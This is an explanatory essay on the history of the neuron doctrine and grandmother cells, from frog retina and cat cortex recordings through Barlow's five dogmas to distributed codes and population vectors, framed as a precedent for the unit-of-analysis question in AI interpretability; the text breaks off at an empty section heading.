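# The neuron doctrine and grandmother cells in neuroscience as a precedent for AI interpretability

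## What neurons, codes and directions are

In the study of perception, the neuron doctrine is the claim that the activity of single nerve cells explains what an animal perceives. The British physiologist Horace Barlow published its best-known version in 1972 as five "dogmas". The doctrine's extreme case is the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds to one specific person or thing, in any view, and to nothing else. For about seventy years neuroscientists have disagreed over whether brains contain such cells and, more broadly, whether to explain a brain neuron by neuron or through the joint activity of many.

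Researchers in AI interpretability, who try to explain what an artificial neural network does from its inputs and internal structure, have a related disagreement. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list finding a suitable unit of analysis among the field's technical challenges. They add that neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier, when they found that the activity of individual neurons often isn't enough to explain how a system computes.

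### Two doctrines with one name

"Neuron doctrine" first named a claim about anatomy. In the late nineteenth century, Camillo Golgi held that nerve tissue forms one continuous web. Santiago Ramón y Cajal, using Golgi's staining method, saw separate cells, and electron microscopists confirmed the gaps between them in the 1950s. Yuste (2015) describes two later extensions of the idea in *From the neuron doctrine to neural networks*. Charles Sherrington made the neuron the unit of function as well as of structure. He also introduced the receptive field, which originally meant the patch of skin where a touch sets off a scratch reflex and later meant the feature of the world that makes a given neuron fire. Barlow extended the doctrine to perception in 1972.

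Cajal could be right even if Barlow is wrong, because separate cells may carry information only jointly, as the digits of a telephone number do. Artificial networks inherit Cajal's anatomical idea. In the McGovern Institute's *Who discovered neurons* (2025), the neuroscientist Mark Harnett traces the power of AI back to Cajal, through the notion of neurons as computational units. This history explains why the networks consist of units, but it doesn't settle whether any single unit means anything. From here on, "neuron doctrine" refers to Barlow's claim.

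### Firing rates and activations

Neurons signal mainly by spikes, brief electrical impulses that travel along the cell's output fibre. A fine electrode close to a cell picks them up. The firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the time over which they are counted, so 27 spikes in half a second is a rate of 54 spikes per second. Most neurons also fire a little when nothing relevant is happening, and a response is a change from this baseline.

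Firing rates vary widely between brain regions. According to *Cortical coding* (Rolls, 2016), neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway, commonly reach 100 spikes per second for their most effective picture. Neurons in the hippocampus, a structure needed for memory, typically peak at 10 to 15 spikes per second, from a baseline below 1. A rate of 12 may therefore be a strong response in the hippocampus but a very weak one in the inferior temporal cortex.

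A firing rate leaves out the exact timing of the spikes. This loss seems small for still pictures of faces and objects. Rolls estimates that the relative timing of spikes in simultaneously recorded neurons accounts for less than 5% of the total information. Fifty milliseconds of firing carried about 65% as much information as 400 milliseconds did about which of 20 faces a monkey was looking at. Yuste is more cautious because a neuron's function could depend on when it fires, whether it fires in step with others, or even its failure to fire. Results with still pictures do not rule this out elsewhere.

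The corresponding number in an artificial network is a unit's activation. The unit computes it by multiplying each incoming number by a weight, adding the products and passing the total through a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. The activation isn't counted over a time window, and in an ordinary network the same input gives the same value every time. A researcher can also read every unit at once, whereas an electrode samples a few cells among millions. Below, "unit" means either one recorded neuron or one coordinate of a layer in an artificial network.

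### Activity as a point in space

A graph can show the activity of two units, A and B, with A's activity on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical. Each point represents the state of the pair at one moment. In an invented example, a first face shown at low, middle and high contrast produces the points (20, 10), (30, 20) and (40, 30), while a second face produces (10, 20), (20, 30) and (30, 40). The points form two parallel rows that rise to the right, with the first face's row below the second's.

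Neither A nor B alone reliably distinguishes the faces, since a value of 20 or 30 fits either face. But A minus B is 10 for every dot in the first row and −10 for every dot in the second, whatever the contrast. A plus B is 30, 50 or 70 for both faces, depending on the contrast, so it gives the contrast but not the face. Both the difference and the sum are weighted sums of A and B, with weights (1, −1) and (1, 1), and each pair of weights is an arrow on the paper. The first arrow points down and to the right, across the rows, and the second points along them.

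With n units the paper becomes a space of n dimensions, which nobody can draw but in which the arithmetic is the same. If the activities are r₁, …, rₙ and the weights w₁, …, wₙ, the reading is

w · r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

and the list of weights is a direction. A single unit is the direction in which one weight is not zero, in other words one of the axes. Every unit is thus a direction, while most directions are not units, and part of the later dispute is over whether the axes deserve special treatment. An n-dimensional space holds only n mutually perpendicular directions but very many that are nearly so, a fact on which the idea of superposition in artificial networks depends.

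Directions matter biologically because a neuron can measure activity along one by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, each scaled by the strength of a synapse. Rolls and his collaborators tested how much information a neuron could recover this way. They decoded faces from recorded neurons by measuring the angle between the population's activity on one trial and its average activity for each face. This simple method recovered about 40% less information than a statistically optimal one, but the information still grew with the number of neurons in the same general way.

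Some information does not lie along any single direction. For example, two on/off units could mark an item as present when they disagree, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and absent when they agree, (0, 0) or (1, 1). If these four points are plotted, no straight line separates the two cases. A weighted sum with a cut-off therefore can't separate them either, and reading the code takes at least one intermediate layer of units. Any code in which many units carry information jointly is called a population code. Directions are the part of such a code that a single receiving cell can read in one step.

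### Local, sparse and dense codes

*Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) orders codes by their activity ratio, the fraction of units active at any one time. In a local code, one active unit represents each item, as each key on a keyboard stands for one character. In a dense code, about half the units are active for a typical item, as in the strings of ones and zeros that computers use to store letters. Sparse codes fall in between, with a small fraction of units active.

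The number of items that five on-off units can represent depends on how many can be on at once. If exactly one is on, they can represent 5 items. If exactly two are on, they can represent 10, the number of ways to choose two units from five. If every pattern is allowed, including all off, they can represent 2⁵ = 32.

| | One active | Two active | Any pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that five units can name | 5 | 10 | 32 |
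| Units needed to name 32 items | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Average number of active units per item | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| One unit lost | one item disappears, four are untouched | four items lose half their pattern, all ten stay distinct | the 32 items merge into 16 pairs |
| Two items present together | no confusion | three possible readings | always looks like a single item |

The confusion in the last row arises, for example, when one item switches on units 1 and 2 and another switches on units 3 and 4. The same four active units could also come from the pairs 1-3 and 2-4, or 1-4 and 2-3. Földiák calls the items that wrongly seem present "ghosts". This code is hardly sparse, with two of five units active (a ratio of 0.4), and ghosts become rare in larger populations. With ten of a hundred units active, there are about 17 trillion possible patterns. Two items together switch on at most twenty units, and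 about one pattern in 94 million uses only units from a given set of twenty.

The toy example does not match the textbook comparison of how well codes tolerate damage. Földiák rates the fault tolerance of dense codes as very high and that of local codes as none. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, attribute the advantage to redundancy. A dense code in a large population has far more patterns than a lifetime could use, so a slightly damaged pattern still resembles the right one more than any other. The five units in the toy example use all 32 patterns, so they lack this redundancy. A local code can also tolerate damage if several units stand for the same item. By Földiák's arithmetic, two copies of a unit that is 99% reliable give 99.99% reliability, provided that they fail independently.

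The type of code also affects learning. With a local code, a network can learn an output for an item in a single trial without disturbing anything already stored, but what it learns about one item does not carry over to similar ones. Dense codes generalize, but training is slow and memories interfere with each other. Földiák concludes that sparse codes keep most of the advantages of both, and many neuroscientists agree with him. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain* disputes this, arguing that sparse codes generalize less well and that inhibitory cells together with silent synapses (connections that exist but are inactive) could supply the learning speed and memory capacity usually credited to sparseness.

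Whether a code is local depends on which items one is asking about. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, illustrates this with a well-known model of reading that has one layer of units for letters and another for words. A letter unit is active for many words, and several letter units are active for each word, so the letter layer is distributed with respect to words but local with respect to letters. Roy infers that a unit is local if its activity has meaning whatever the other units are doing, and by that test he finds local units throughout the brain. The test is weak, because a neuron can pass it while carrying only a little of the information needed to identify an item. Rolls, who rejects grandmother cells, also finds that single neurons are informative by themselves, but on average one neuron gave only 0.34 of the 4.3 bits needed to identify which of 20 faces was present.

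Sparseness describes how few units respond to a given stimulus, and selectivity describes how few stimuli a given unit responds to. Recording from one cell with an electrode measures that cell's selectivity. For on/off units, average sparseness and average selectivity are equal over the same set of units and stimuli, but experimenters seldom have a fair sample of either units or stimuli. A cell that responds to a single object will stay near its baseline for everything else, and a researcher with limited time will move on to another cell. Földiák concluded that the methods of the time could not be expected to find extremely selective cells, and that a cell that responded to only one of the pictures shown might have responded to others outside the set.

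Firing rates are also graded, so there is no sharp line between active and inactive neurons. Rolls measures how broadly a neuron is tuned by dividing the square of its mean firing rate across stimuli by the mean of its squared rates. The result is 1 for a neuron that fires equally to every stimulus and 1/S for one that fires to only one of S stimuli. With 68 pictures, the minimum is 0.015. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex averaged 0.65, or 0.33 after Rolls and his colleague subtracted the baseline. At least ten times as many neurons had not responded to any of the pictures. The share of cells that appear active therefore depends on what the experimenter counts.

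### Three questions about a unit

An experimenter who shows pictures and counts spikes learns what a unit responds to, but not what the rest of the system reads from it or what changes when it is removed. These three properties can differ. Two units might fire for the same face when only one has outgoing connections. They are equally selective, but the system reads nothing from the unconnected one. If both are connected, removing either may change nothing, because the other still signals the face. A third unit might fire steadily whatever the picture, and so have no selectivity, yet removing it might leave the cells it feeds too far below threshold to respond.

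Yuste similarly warns that, in brains, a neuron's response to an input does not establish that the neuron's role in the circuit is to signal that input. Decoding studies go a little further by showing that a scientist's computer can extract information from neural activity with a certain method. Other evidence is needed to show whether any cell in the animal uses that information in the same way.

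In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues used light to activate chosen neurons in the part of the mouse cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They varied how many neurons they activated while the mice performed a detection task, and found that the lower limit for detection was about 14. This is not a universal minimum, since Yuste cites earlier experiments in which electrically stimulating even a single neuron altered an animal's behaviour. These results show that behaviour can depend on very few cells, but not that those cells stand for anything in particular, because noticing that something happened is a much simpler task than recognizing a face.

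*Grandmother cells (2023)* describes a Kohonen network, whose units compete to respond to each input, given the task of telling trees from other things. Some units became specific to one category, but removing a subset of them did not affect the network's performance. The same article reports that the literature on agnosia, the loss of the ability to recognize things after brain damage, contains no case of a patient who lost one face or one object and kept everything else. The absence of such cases is strong evidence against a brain with exactly one indispensable cell per item. It is weaker evidence against a code with many copies of each cell, which would survive the same losses, and a brain lesion rarely destroys only the cells for one item anyway.

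In an artificial network, a researcher can investigate all three questions for the same unit by recording its activations, tracing its outgoing weights and setting it to zero. In a human brain, researchers can usually investigate only the first, and much of the evidence for and against Barlow's claims bears only on that question.

The three main candidates for the unit of explanation are the neuron, the direction and the population of neurons. Which is right for the brain, and is the answer relevant to AI models?

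## Feature detectors, grandmother cells and Barlow's doctrine, 1953 to 1972

Barlow's argument for the single neuron goes back to recordings from the frog's eye. A frog has about a million light receptors, which feed half a million ganglion cells through a layer of connecting cells. The ganglion cells' output fibres form the optic nerve. In the late 1930s the physiologist Keffer Hartline recorded from single fibres while shining small spots of light on the retina. Some fibres fired when the spot came on (ON), some when it went off (OFF), and some briefly both times (ON-OFF). Each fibre responded only to spots in one patch of the retina, called its receptive field.

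In *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina*, Barlow (1953) studied how light in different parts of a cell's receptive field combines. In OFF cells, dimming at the edge of the field strengthened the response to dimming at the centre, but in ON-OFF cells, a light at the far edge weakened the response to a light at the centre. The ON-OFF cells were also very sensitive to movement, and their receptive fields were about the size of a fly at the distance from which a frog can strike. Barlow went beyond describing the cells' response to light and proposed what the frog uses them for, concluding that they "act as fly detectors" (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Feature detection (nervous system)*).

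### Bug perceivers

Six years later, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues at MIT argued in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959) that small spots of light were the wrong stimulus. If the retina picks out patterns, they reasoned, the laws found with spots might be true but misleading. They placed a live frog in front of the hollow side of a grey aluminium hemisphere and used magnets to move discs, squares and other objects across it. As the objects moved, they recorded from single fibres in the optic nerve, or from the fibres' endings in the tectum, the frog's main visual centre. Almost all the fibres fell into four types, none of which was much affected by changes in overall brightness.

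| Type of fibre | What makes it fire | Approximate width of receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | a sharp edge, moving or at rest | 2° |
| Net convexity | a small dark object that moves into the field | 7° |
| Moving edge | any edge, but only while it moves | 12° |
| Net dimming | a fall in light, most of all at the centre | 15° |

The convexity fibres impressed the group most. A dark square 8° wide produced a good response when it entered the receptive field corner first, but none when it entered edge first. A fibre did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Frogs snap at small moving things and starve among food that lies still, so the fibres responded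 to similar things as the frog itself. The group was tempted to call them "bug perceivers".

These cells were different from Barlow's fly detectors. Lettvin and colleagues equated his ON-OFF units with their moving-edge fibres, which respond to almost any moving edge, long or short, dark or light. The two laboratories had therefore attributed insect detection to different cells, and each name reflected the stimuli the experimenters had tried. Barlow grew wary of such names. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes a 1964 paper in which he and two colleagues agree with most of Lettvin's ideas but "do not feel happy with the names they give their units".

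The frog experiments also gave some evidence that each type of fibre ends in its own layer of the tectum. Each layer contains a map of the whole retina, and the four maps are lined up one above another. When the group cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and checked about three months later, the fibres had grown back to roughly the right places and to the right layers. A spike can therefore signal convexity or dimming, depending on which fibre carries it, an arrangement physiologists call a labelled line. But a cell in the tectum that reaches up through all four layers receives four measurements of the same spot, and Lettvin and colleagues suggested that the frog uses the combination to find the outlines of objects. Even in their account, one fibre was not enough to pick out an object. They also did not disable the convexity fibres to see whether the frog stopped catching flies.

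In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow recalls that neither he nor Hartline at first believed much of what Lettvin's group reported, least of all that some ganglion cells respond to movement in only one direction. He then remembered a few odd recordings of his own that he had passed over because they did not fit the hypothesis he was testing. He became fully convinced in 1963, when he and R. M. Hill found direction-selective cells in the rabbit's retina. These cells kept their preferred direction across large changes in brightness, and whether the moving spot was lighter or darker than the background.

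### How a cell could become selective

In the cat's visual cortex, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells with more elaborate requirements. Mollon (1977), in *Neural Analysis*, describes typical examples of the types they defined in 1962 and 1965:

- A simple cell fired most to a vertical slit of light through the centre of its field, and less if the slit tilted or shifted. An experimenter could predict its response to a bar from a map made with flashing spots.
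- A complex cell responded to a horizontal slit anywhere in a field 3° across. A large rectangle that covered the whole upper or lower half of the field had no effect, so the cell wasn't just adding up light.
- A lower-order hypercomplex cell needed a bar of the right orientation that also ended within certain limits. Its best length was about 3°, and longer bars weakened the response.
- A higher-order hypercomplex cell responded to a narrow tongue at either of two orientations 90° apart, wherever in the field it appeared.

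Hubel and Wiesel proposed that cells of each type receive their inputs from cells of the preceding type. Barlow called the principle selective summation and described it in terms of logic. Suppose three cells respond to three neighbouring parts of a bar, and a fourth fires only when all three do. The fourth cell computes something close to "and", so it responds to the whole bar but not to a fragment. If the three cells instead respond to the same bar in different positions, and the fourth fires when any one of them does, it computes "or" and responds to the bar in any of those positions. Alternating the two operations yields cells that respond to increasingly specific shapes over an increasingly wide range of positions.

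Barlow thought this scheme didn't explain how a cell avoids responding to the many stimuli that contain only part of its pattern, which he argued is harder than responding to the pattern itself. Barlow and Levick (1965) had ruled out Hubel and Wiesel's explanation of direction selectivity for the rabbit's retina and proposed a veto instead. In their model, each region of the retina sends an inhibitory signal sideways, always in the same direction. A spot moving in that direction reaches each new region together with the inhibition from the region before, which cancels the response. A spot moving the opposite way reaches each region before the inhibition does, so the ganglion cell fires. Barlow generalized this to a rule: a cell fires if (a or b or c) and not (p or q), where the letters stand for inputs. The cell is general because any of a, b or c can make it fire, and specific because p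 or q can veto the response.

It was an open question how far up the brain such a chain could go. Hubel and Wiesel ended their 1965 paper by admitting that the three cortical areas they had studied went only a short way towards explaining how animals perceive everyday shapes. By 1977 Mollon considered their classification of cells still useful but the hierarchical model it had inspired no longer tenable. The idea of a cell for each object owed more to that model, which was a hypothesis about how the cells were wired together, than to the response types Hubel and Wiesel had observed.

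### Gnostic units, hands and faces

In *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic units", neurons at the end of the chain of sensory processing that each respond to a complex object such as a face or a hand. He grouped them into "gnostic fields", areas of cortex devoted to categories such as faces, emotional expressions, large objects, small objects that one can handle, and voices. He predicted that damage to one field should destroy recognition of one category and spare the others.

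Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, identifies three sources for Konorski's proposal. The first was Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy of cells in the visual cortex. The second was work by Karl Pribram, Mortimer Mishkin and others showing that removing a monkey's inferior temporal cortex impairs its ability to tell objects apart by sight. At the time, most physiologists of vision had never heard of the area. The third was agnosia in people with brain damage, which Konorski knew from the clinical literature and from treating many head wounds in an army hospital in the Caucasus during the Second World War. The second and third sources supported gnostic fields, but they concerned whole areas of cortex. Only the first concerned single cells, and those cells responded to features much simpler than faces.

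Charles Gross, who wrote this history, reviewed Konorski's book for *Science* in 1968. Soon afterwards, he and his colleagues at MIT recorded from single neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. Some neurons responded selectively to hands and others to faces. Gross and Rocha-Miranda (1972) introduce their results with the idea that neurons respond to more specific stimuli at each successive stage of vision. Gross says that familiarity with Konorski's units, Lettvin's work on frogs and Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats probably prepared the group to notice such cells. Konorski thought the findings confirmed his theory, and for some time these cells were the best evidence that grandmother cells exist. Other laboratories began to confirm and extend the findings about ten years later.

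Face cells did not meet the strict definition of a grandmother cell. Gross points out that even the most selective ones usually fire to several faces, though more weakly to some than to others. Different cells also respond to different aspects of a face. He concludes that a group of these cells represents a particular face through their joint activity. Much later, researchers described face cells as measuring position along the axes of a space of possible faces. Physiologists also did not find comparable cells for most other things that matter to monkeys, such as fruit and branches. A brain with one cell type per familiar object should have cells for those too.

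### Eighteen thousand mother cells

The name "grandmother cell" comes from a joke. Jerome Lettvin, of the frog experiments, told his MIT students about an imaginary Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who believes that specific cells contain ideas. The surgeon finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in the flesh, in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. He destroys all of them in his patient Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Afterwards Portnoy remembers his father. He also remembers a red dress that moved about the house and the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he can't say who wore the dress or made the blintzes. Pleased with the result, Akakhievitch goes on to study grandmother cells.

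The date of the story is uncertain. Gross's abstract gives 1967, but his text gives about 1969. *Grandmother cells* places the term two years after Konorski's book, also in 1969. The later date fits better because Roth's novel came out that year. The surviving version is abridged from a letter Lettvin sent to Barlow in 1995, so some of its details may date from after 1969.

In this version, thousands of cells rather than one represent a mother. Gross therefore allows for many cells that respond identically to a grandmother, so losing one or two need not matter.

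The story is also ambiguous about whether the cells represent a category or an individual. They respond to "a mother", yet after the operation Portnoy still understands what a mother is and has lost only the concept of his own. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that the same ambiguity made the idea hard to test, because neuroscientists often did not say whether they meant a cell for my grandmother or for any grandmother. She also objects to equating grandmother cells with gnostic units, whereas Gross calls the two virtually identical. The distinction affects how one interprets the evidence, because a neuron that fires to all faces could be a gnostic unit for the category of faces but not a grandmother cell.

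### The five dogmas

In *Single Units and Sensation* (1972), Barlow asked how the firing of single neurons relates to what a person experiences. He answered with five dogmas, which he called speculative.

**1. Understanding what a nervous system does requires a description of how its cells interact, not of anything larger or smaller.** Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow* reproduces a longer wording, in which it is enough to describe what each cell transmits to others and how it responds to what they transmit. The dogma therefore covers circuits as well as isolated cells. Barlow's evidence was that, over twenty years, physiologists recording from one fibre at a time had found responses that made sense for the animal's life. A function that depends on a collective property missing from cell-by-cell descriptions would be evidence against the dogma. Lettvin's group had recorded a possible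 example in the frog. After sudden darkness, fibres that respond to dimming fired in step across distant parts of the retina, and the surface of the tectum showed a strong oscillation that began at about 18 cycles per second, but nobody had shown that the frog uses this activity.

**2. Sensory systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.** Barlow had argued since 1961 that sensory pathways remove redundancy, the part of a message that a receiver could predict from the rest. The frog's eye partly fits this principle. Given Hartline and Barlow's findings, the optic nerve should fall almost silent when nothing in view changes, but Lettvin's contrast fibres keep firing at a stationary edge. The dogma would be in doubt if activity did not become sparser at higher levels, or did so only by discarding information that the animal needs. The broad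 tuning that Rolls later measured in inferior temporal cortex counts against an extreme version of the dogma, although many more cells had not responded at all.

**3. The stimuli that trigger sensory neurons match redundant patterns in the world, through both development and experience.** Here a redundant pattern is a set of events that tend to occur together, such as the points along an edge. The regrown fibres in Lettvin's frogs showed how precisely development can order connections. The role of experience was less clear in 1972, and Barwich describes whether specialization is hard-wired or learned as a central question of the period. Later experiments supported Barlow. Gross reports that training can make cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex highly specific to arbitrary objects. Evidence that trigger features are unrelated to the statistics of an animal's surroundings would count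 against the dogma.

**4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a word stands for.** Barlow's evidence was the trend towards greater specificity in the visual cortex, and Gross's first hand and face cells. The direct test is to remove the selective cells. *Grandmother cells* cites a study that found finely tuned, category-specific neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Leaving these neurons out of the analysis did not reduce the accuracy of categorization, so broadly tuned cells evidently carried enough information for the task. But the monkeys still had the selective neurons, and the result does not show which cells they relied on.

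**5. A high firing rate means high certainty that the trigger feature is present.** This was Barlow's proposal about what graded responses are for, which he had worked out in 1969.

Barlow reasoned from the example of a person who enters a dark house and must decide whether a swing door is open or shut. The person has to weigh what they see against their prior expectations and the consequences of walking into a closed door. Probabilities matter more than light intensities for that calculation. Barlow therefore imagined an ideal ON cell that performs a statistical test. Its null hypothesis is that the light has not increased, and it fires in proportion to −log p, where p is the probability of the observed light under that hypothesis.

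The result depends on the background light. If the retina has been absorbing 10 quanta (single units of light) per interval and then absorbs 15, a count at least that high would occur by chance about 8% of the time. If it has been absorbing 100 and then absorbs 150, the probability is about two in a million. Both are 50% increases, but −log₁₀ p is about 1.1 in the first case and 5.7 in the second. An ideal cell should therefore respond more steeply in brighter light.

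Barlow and Levick compared the ideal cell with an ON-centre and an OFF-centre ganglion cell in the cat. Like the ideal cell, both responded more steeply at higher light levels, but unlike it, they levelled off at around 100 impulses per second. The match was encouraging, but it came from retinal cells, and the dogma is about neurons high in the visual system. Moving-edge fibres in the frog fire faster when the edge moves faster, which could mean that the firing rate represents speed rather than the strength of the evidence. A defender of Barlow could reply that faster movement is also stronger evidence of movement. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the speed while holding the reliability of the evidence constant.

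### The economy argument and cardinal cells

A short calculation shows how Barlow's second dogma leads to the third. If neuron A fires for event a and neuron B for event b, and each event occurs 10% of the time, an average of 0.20 neurons are active. A third neuron, C, can be added that fires when both events occur and silences A and B. The three neurons still distinguish all four cases (neither event, a alone, b alone, both), so the code loses no information. If a and b occur together 9% of the time, the average number of active neurons falls to 0.11. If they are independent, they occur together 1% of the time and the average falls only to 0.19. An extra neuron therefore reduces activity much more when it stands for events that tend to occur together than when it stands for a chance combination. Repeating the step at each level produces neurons for edges, then for larger regularities, and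 eventually for things that have names.

The fewest neurons that could be active at once is one, but the brain would then need a separate neuron for every complete scene. If each scene contains ten of 1,000 possible features, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible scenes, while a human brain has fewer than 10¹¹ neurons. One thousand neurons, one for each feature, could represent all of these scenes with ten active at a time. Scenes with features in common would also share active neurons, whereas separate scene neurons would not show the overlap. The economy argument therefore favours a small number of active neurons, but well above one, because the total number of neurons is also limited.

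Barlow rejected grandmother cells on related grounds. According to Gross, he thought that a percept has too many dimensions for a single cell to represent, since the same grandmother may be near or far, smiling or angry, in a red dress or a blue one. He proposed that a small number of cells, which he called "cardinal" cells, represent a percept together. The name was a reply to William James, who in 1890 had written of a "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached and on which the influence of all other cells converges. The neurophysiologist Charles Sherrington had rejected the pontifical cell in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow's position lay between the two, with several cells representing a percept, but far fewer than in Sherrington's democracy.

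Neurons that each represent something as complex as a word fit this picture, because people describe most scenes with several words. One cardinal cell might stand for "elderly", another for "smiling" and another for "woman", and the percept would be the combination. Barlow could still call his view a neuron doctrine because each cell has a meaning of its own. His view describes a sparse population code in which each neuron is a meaningful axis.

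Later writers have often credited Barlow with the view he rejected. Part of the confusion comes from the similarity between proposals. Quian Quiroga, in *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, treats pontifical, gnostic, grandmother and cardinal cells as related ideas, and readers who remember only that they are related can easily forget that they differ in the number of cells involved. Barwich's history cites what appears to be Barlow's 1972 paper twice, once for the early dismissal of grandmother cells and once as an example of support for them. Barwich also quotes Hubel as doubting that a cell for one particular item exists, while admitting that he had no good alternative.

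### Marr's objection

David Marr, who worked on human and computer vision at MIT, accepted much of this but thought it missed something essential. In the epilogue to his book *Vision* (1982), written as an imagined conversation, he agrees with Barlow that nothing else in the brain looks at what the cells are doing, so cells are "the ultimate correlates of perception". But he objects that the first dogma leaves out what he calls the computational theory, an account of what a system computes and why. In Marr's view, someone could know what every cell in the visual system responds to and still not know what problem the system solves.

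Mollon's chapter contains a good example of recordings that fit several accounts of what neurons do, although he does not present it as one. Physiologists had found neurons that respond best to stripes of a particular fineness. Some researchers inferred that the visual system breaks an image into waves, as in Fourier analysis, and recognizes objects from the result. Mollon notes that the same neurons could instead measure surface texture, which would help separate objects from their background or judge distance. They might also let a person attend to a whole page or to one letter on it. Further recordings of the same kind would not decide between these accounts.

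Marr also thought the field had stalled. After the discoveries of the 1950s and 1960s, he wrote, no physiologist in the 1970s had recorded new and clear high-level correlates of perception. Gross's hand and face cells are an obvious exception, though few others had followed them up by then. Marr blamed the stall on a lack of theory more than a lack of data.

A defender of Barlow can answer that his other dogmas contain a theory of the kind Marr wanted. The second gives the system a goal, which is to form a complete representation with little activity, and the third derives from that goal which features neurons should represent. The fifth starts from the information that a rational decision requires, then turns to the cells. In 1969 Barlow had calculated what an ideal cell would do before comparing it with a real one, so it is unfair to treat him as someone who merely collected responses.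 The defender also has some case against Marr's reading of the first dogma, because that dogma concerns where to look for an explanation and need not contain the whole of it.

The defence works less well for particular cells, because a general preference for economy does not explain why a monkey has many cells for faces and hardly any for bananas. Gross argues that a monkey needs to tell individual faces apart more than individual bananas, and that faces are so alike that this takes more specialized cells. He reached this explanation by asking what monkeys need to do, which is the kind of question Marr wanted physiologists to ask first.

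## Single cells against populations, 1980 to 1998

Barlow's doctrine treated a broadly tuned neuron as a stage on the way to a more specific one. In the 1980s, researchers building networks of simple computing units gave a reason broad tuning might be useful in itself. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, compared local codes with distributed representations, in which a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing and each unit helps represent many things.

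They proposed that representations are distributed within groups of units, not across the whole brain. Mental images and sentence structures, for example, would still need separate groups. Evidence that a patch of cortex specializes in faces therefore doesn't count against a distributed code, and Konorski's gnostic fields could exist even if his gnostic units do not.

### Coarse coding

Suppose a network has 1,000 on-off units to record the position of a dot on a square sheet. A local scheme divides the sheet into 1,000 non-overlapping zones and gives each zone a unit. About 32 zones fit along each side, so the network can distinguish about 32 positions on a straight line across the sheet.

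Hinton and colleagues instead scattered large, overlapping circles over the sheet at random. A unit is on whenever the dot lies inside its circle. As the dot moves along the line, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a circle, so the network can distinguish roughly as many positions as there are edges on the line. If the sheet has sides of length 1 and the circles have radius r, the line cuts every circle whose centre lies within r of it. With n units, the line therefore cuts about 2rn circles and crosses about 4rn edges. With 1,000 units and a radius of 0.05, the network distinguishes about 200 positions. Doubling the radius raises the number to about 400, although each unit then gives less information about where the dot is.

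More generally, for a feature that takes k numbers to describe, accuracy along a line is proportional to n × r^(k−1). When k = 1, wider tuning doesn't improve accuracy. An edge in three-dimensional space that stops at a certain point takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding. They suggested that the wide receptive fields of some cells in the visual cortex might help locate a feature precisely, whereas physiologists often interpreted such fields as a first step towards recognizing a shape wherever it appears.

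Coarse coding fails when features crowd together, because many arrangements of dots then switch on the same units. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be about as wide as the distance between features that are present at the same time. Nearby dots activate similar sets of units and so have similar effects on whatever reads the code, which helps only if they call for similar responses. The calculation also assumes perfectly reliable units. A real neuron's response to the same stimulus varies, and this noise became central to the dispute over single cells.

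### The population vector

In the same year, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed how broadly tuned cells in a monkey's motor cortex could together specify the direction of an arm movement. A typical cell fired most for one direction, its preferred direction, and gradually less as the movement turned away from it. To combine the cells, the group gave each one an arrow in its preferred direction, scaled the arrow by the cell's activity during the movement, and added the arrows. In its simplest form, this population vector is

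P = (r₁ − b₁)c₁ + (r₂ − b₂)c₂ + … + (rₙ − bₙ)cₙ,

where rᵢ is the firing rate of cell i, bᵢ its baseline and cᵢ an arrow of length 1 in its preferred direction.

In a made-up example, four cells prefer movements at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Each fires at 10 + 10 cos(d) spikes per second, where d is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction. The monkey moves its arm at 30°.

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from baseline | Contribution along 0° | Contribution along 90° |
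|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 18.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 90° | 15 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 180° | 1.3 | −8.7 | 8.7 | 0 |
| 270° | 5 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Sum | | | 17.3 | 10 |

When a cell fires below its baseline, its arrow points away from its preferred direction, so the third and fourth cells add to the total. The total runs 17.3 along 0° and 10 along 90°, so it points at 30°, although no cell prefers that direction. The calculation is two weighted sums of the four cells' activity, with weights (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), so it reads that activity along two directions in the sense introduced earlier. The result is exact here because the cells have perfect cosine tuning and evenly spaced preferences.

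In the monkeys, the population vector pointed close to the direction of the actual movement. This showed that the information was available in the cells' activity, but not that the spinal cord or any other structure adds up the vectors. The result also did not refute Barlow outright, because each cell in the sum is still labeled with a preferred direction, though later work on neural manifolds in the motor cortex questioned even those labels.

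### One neuron against a monkey

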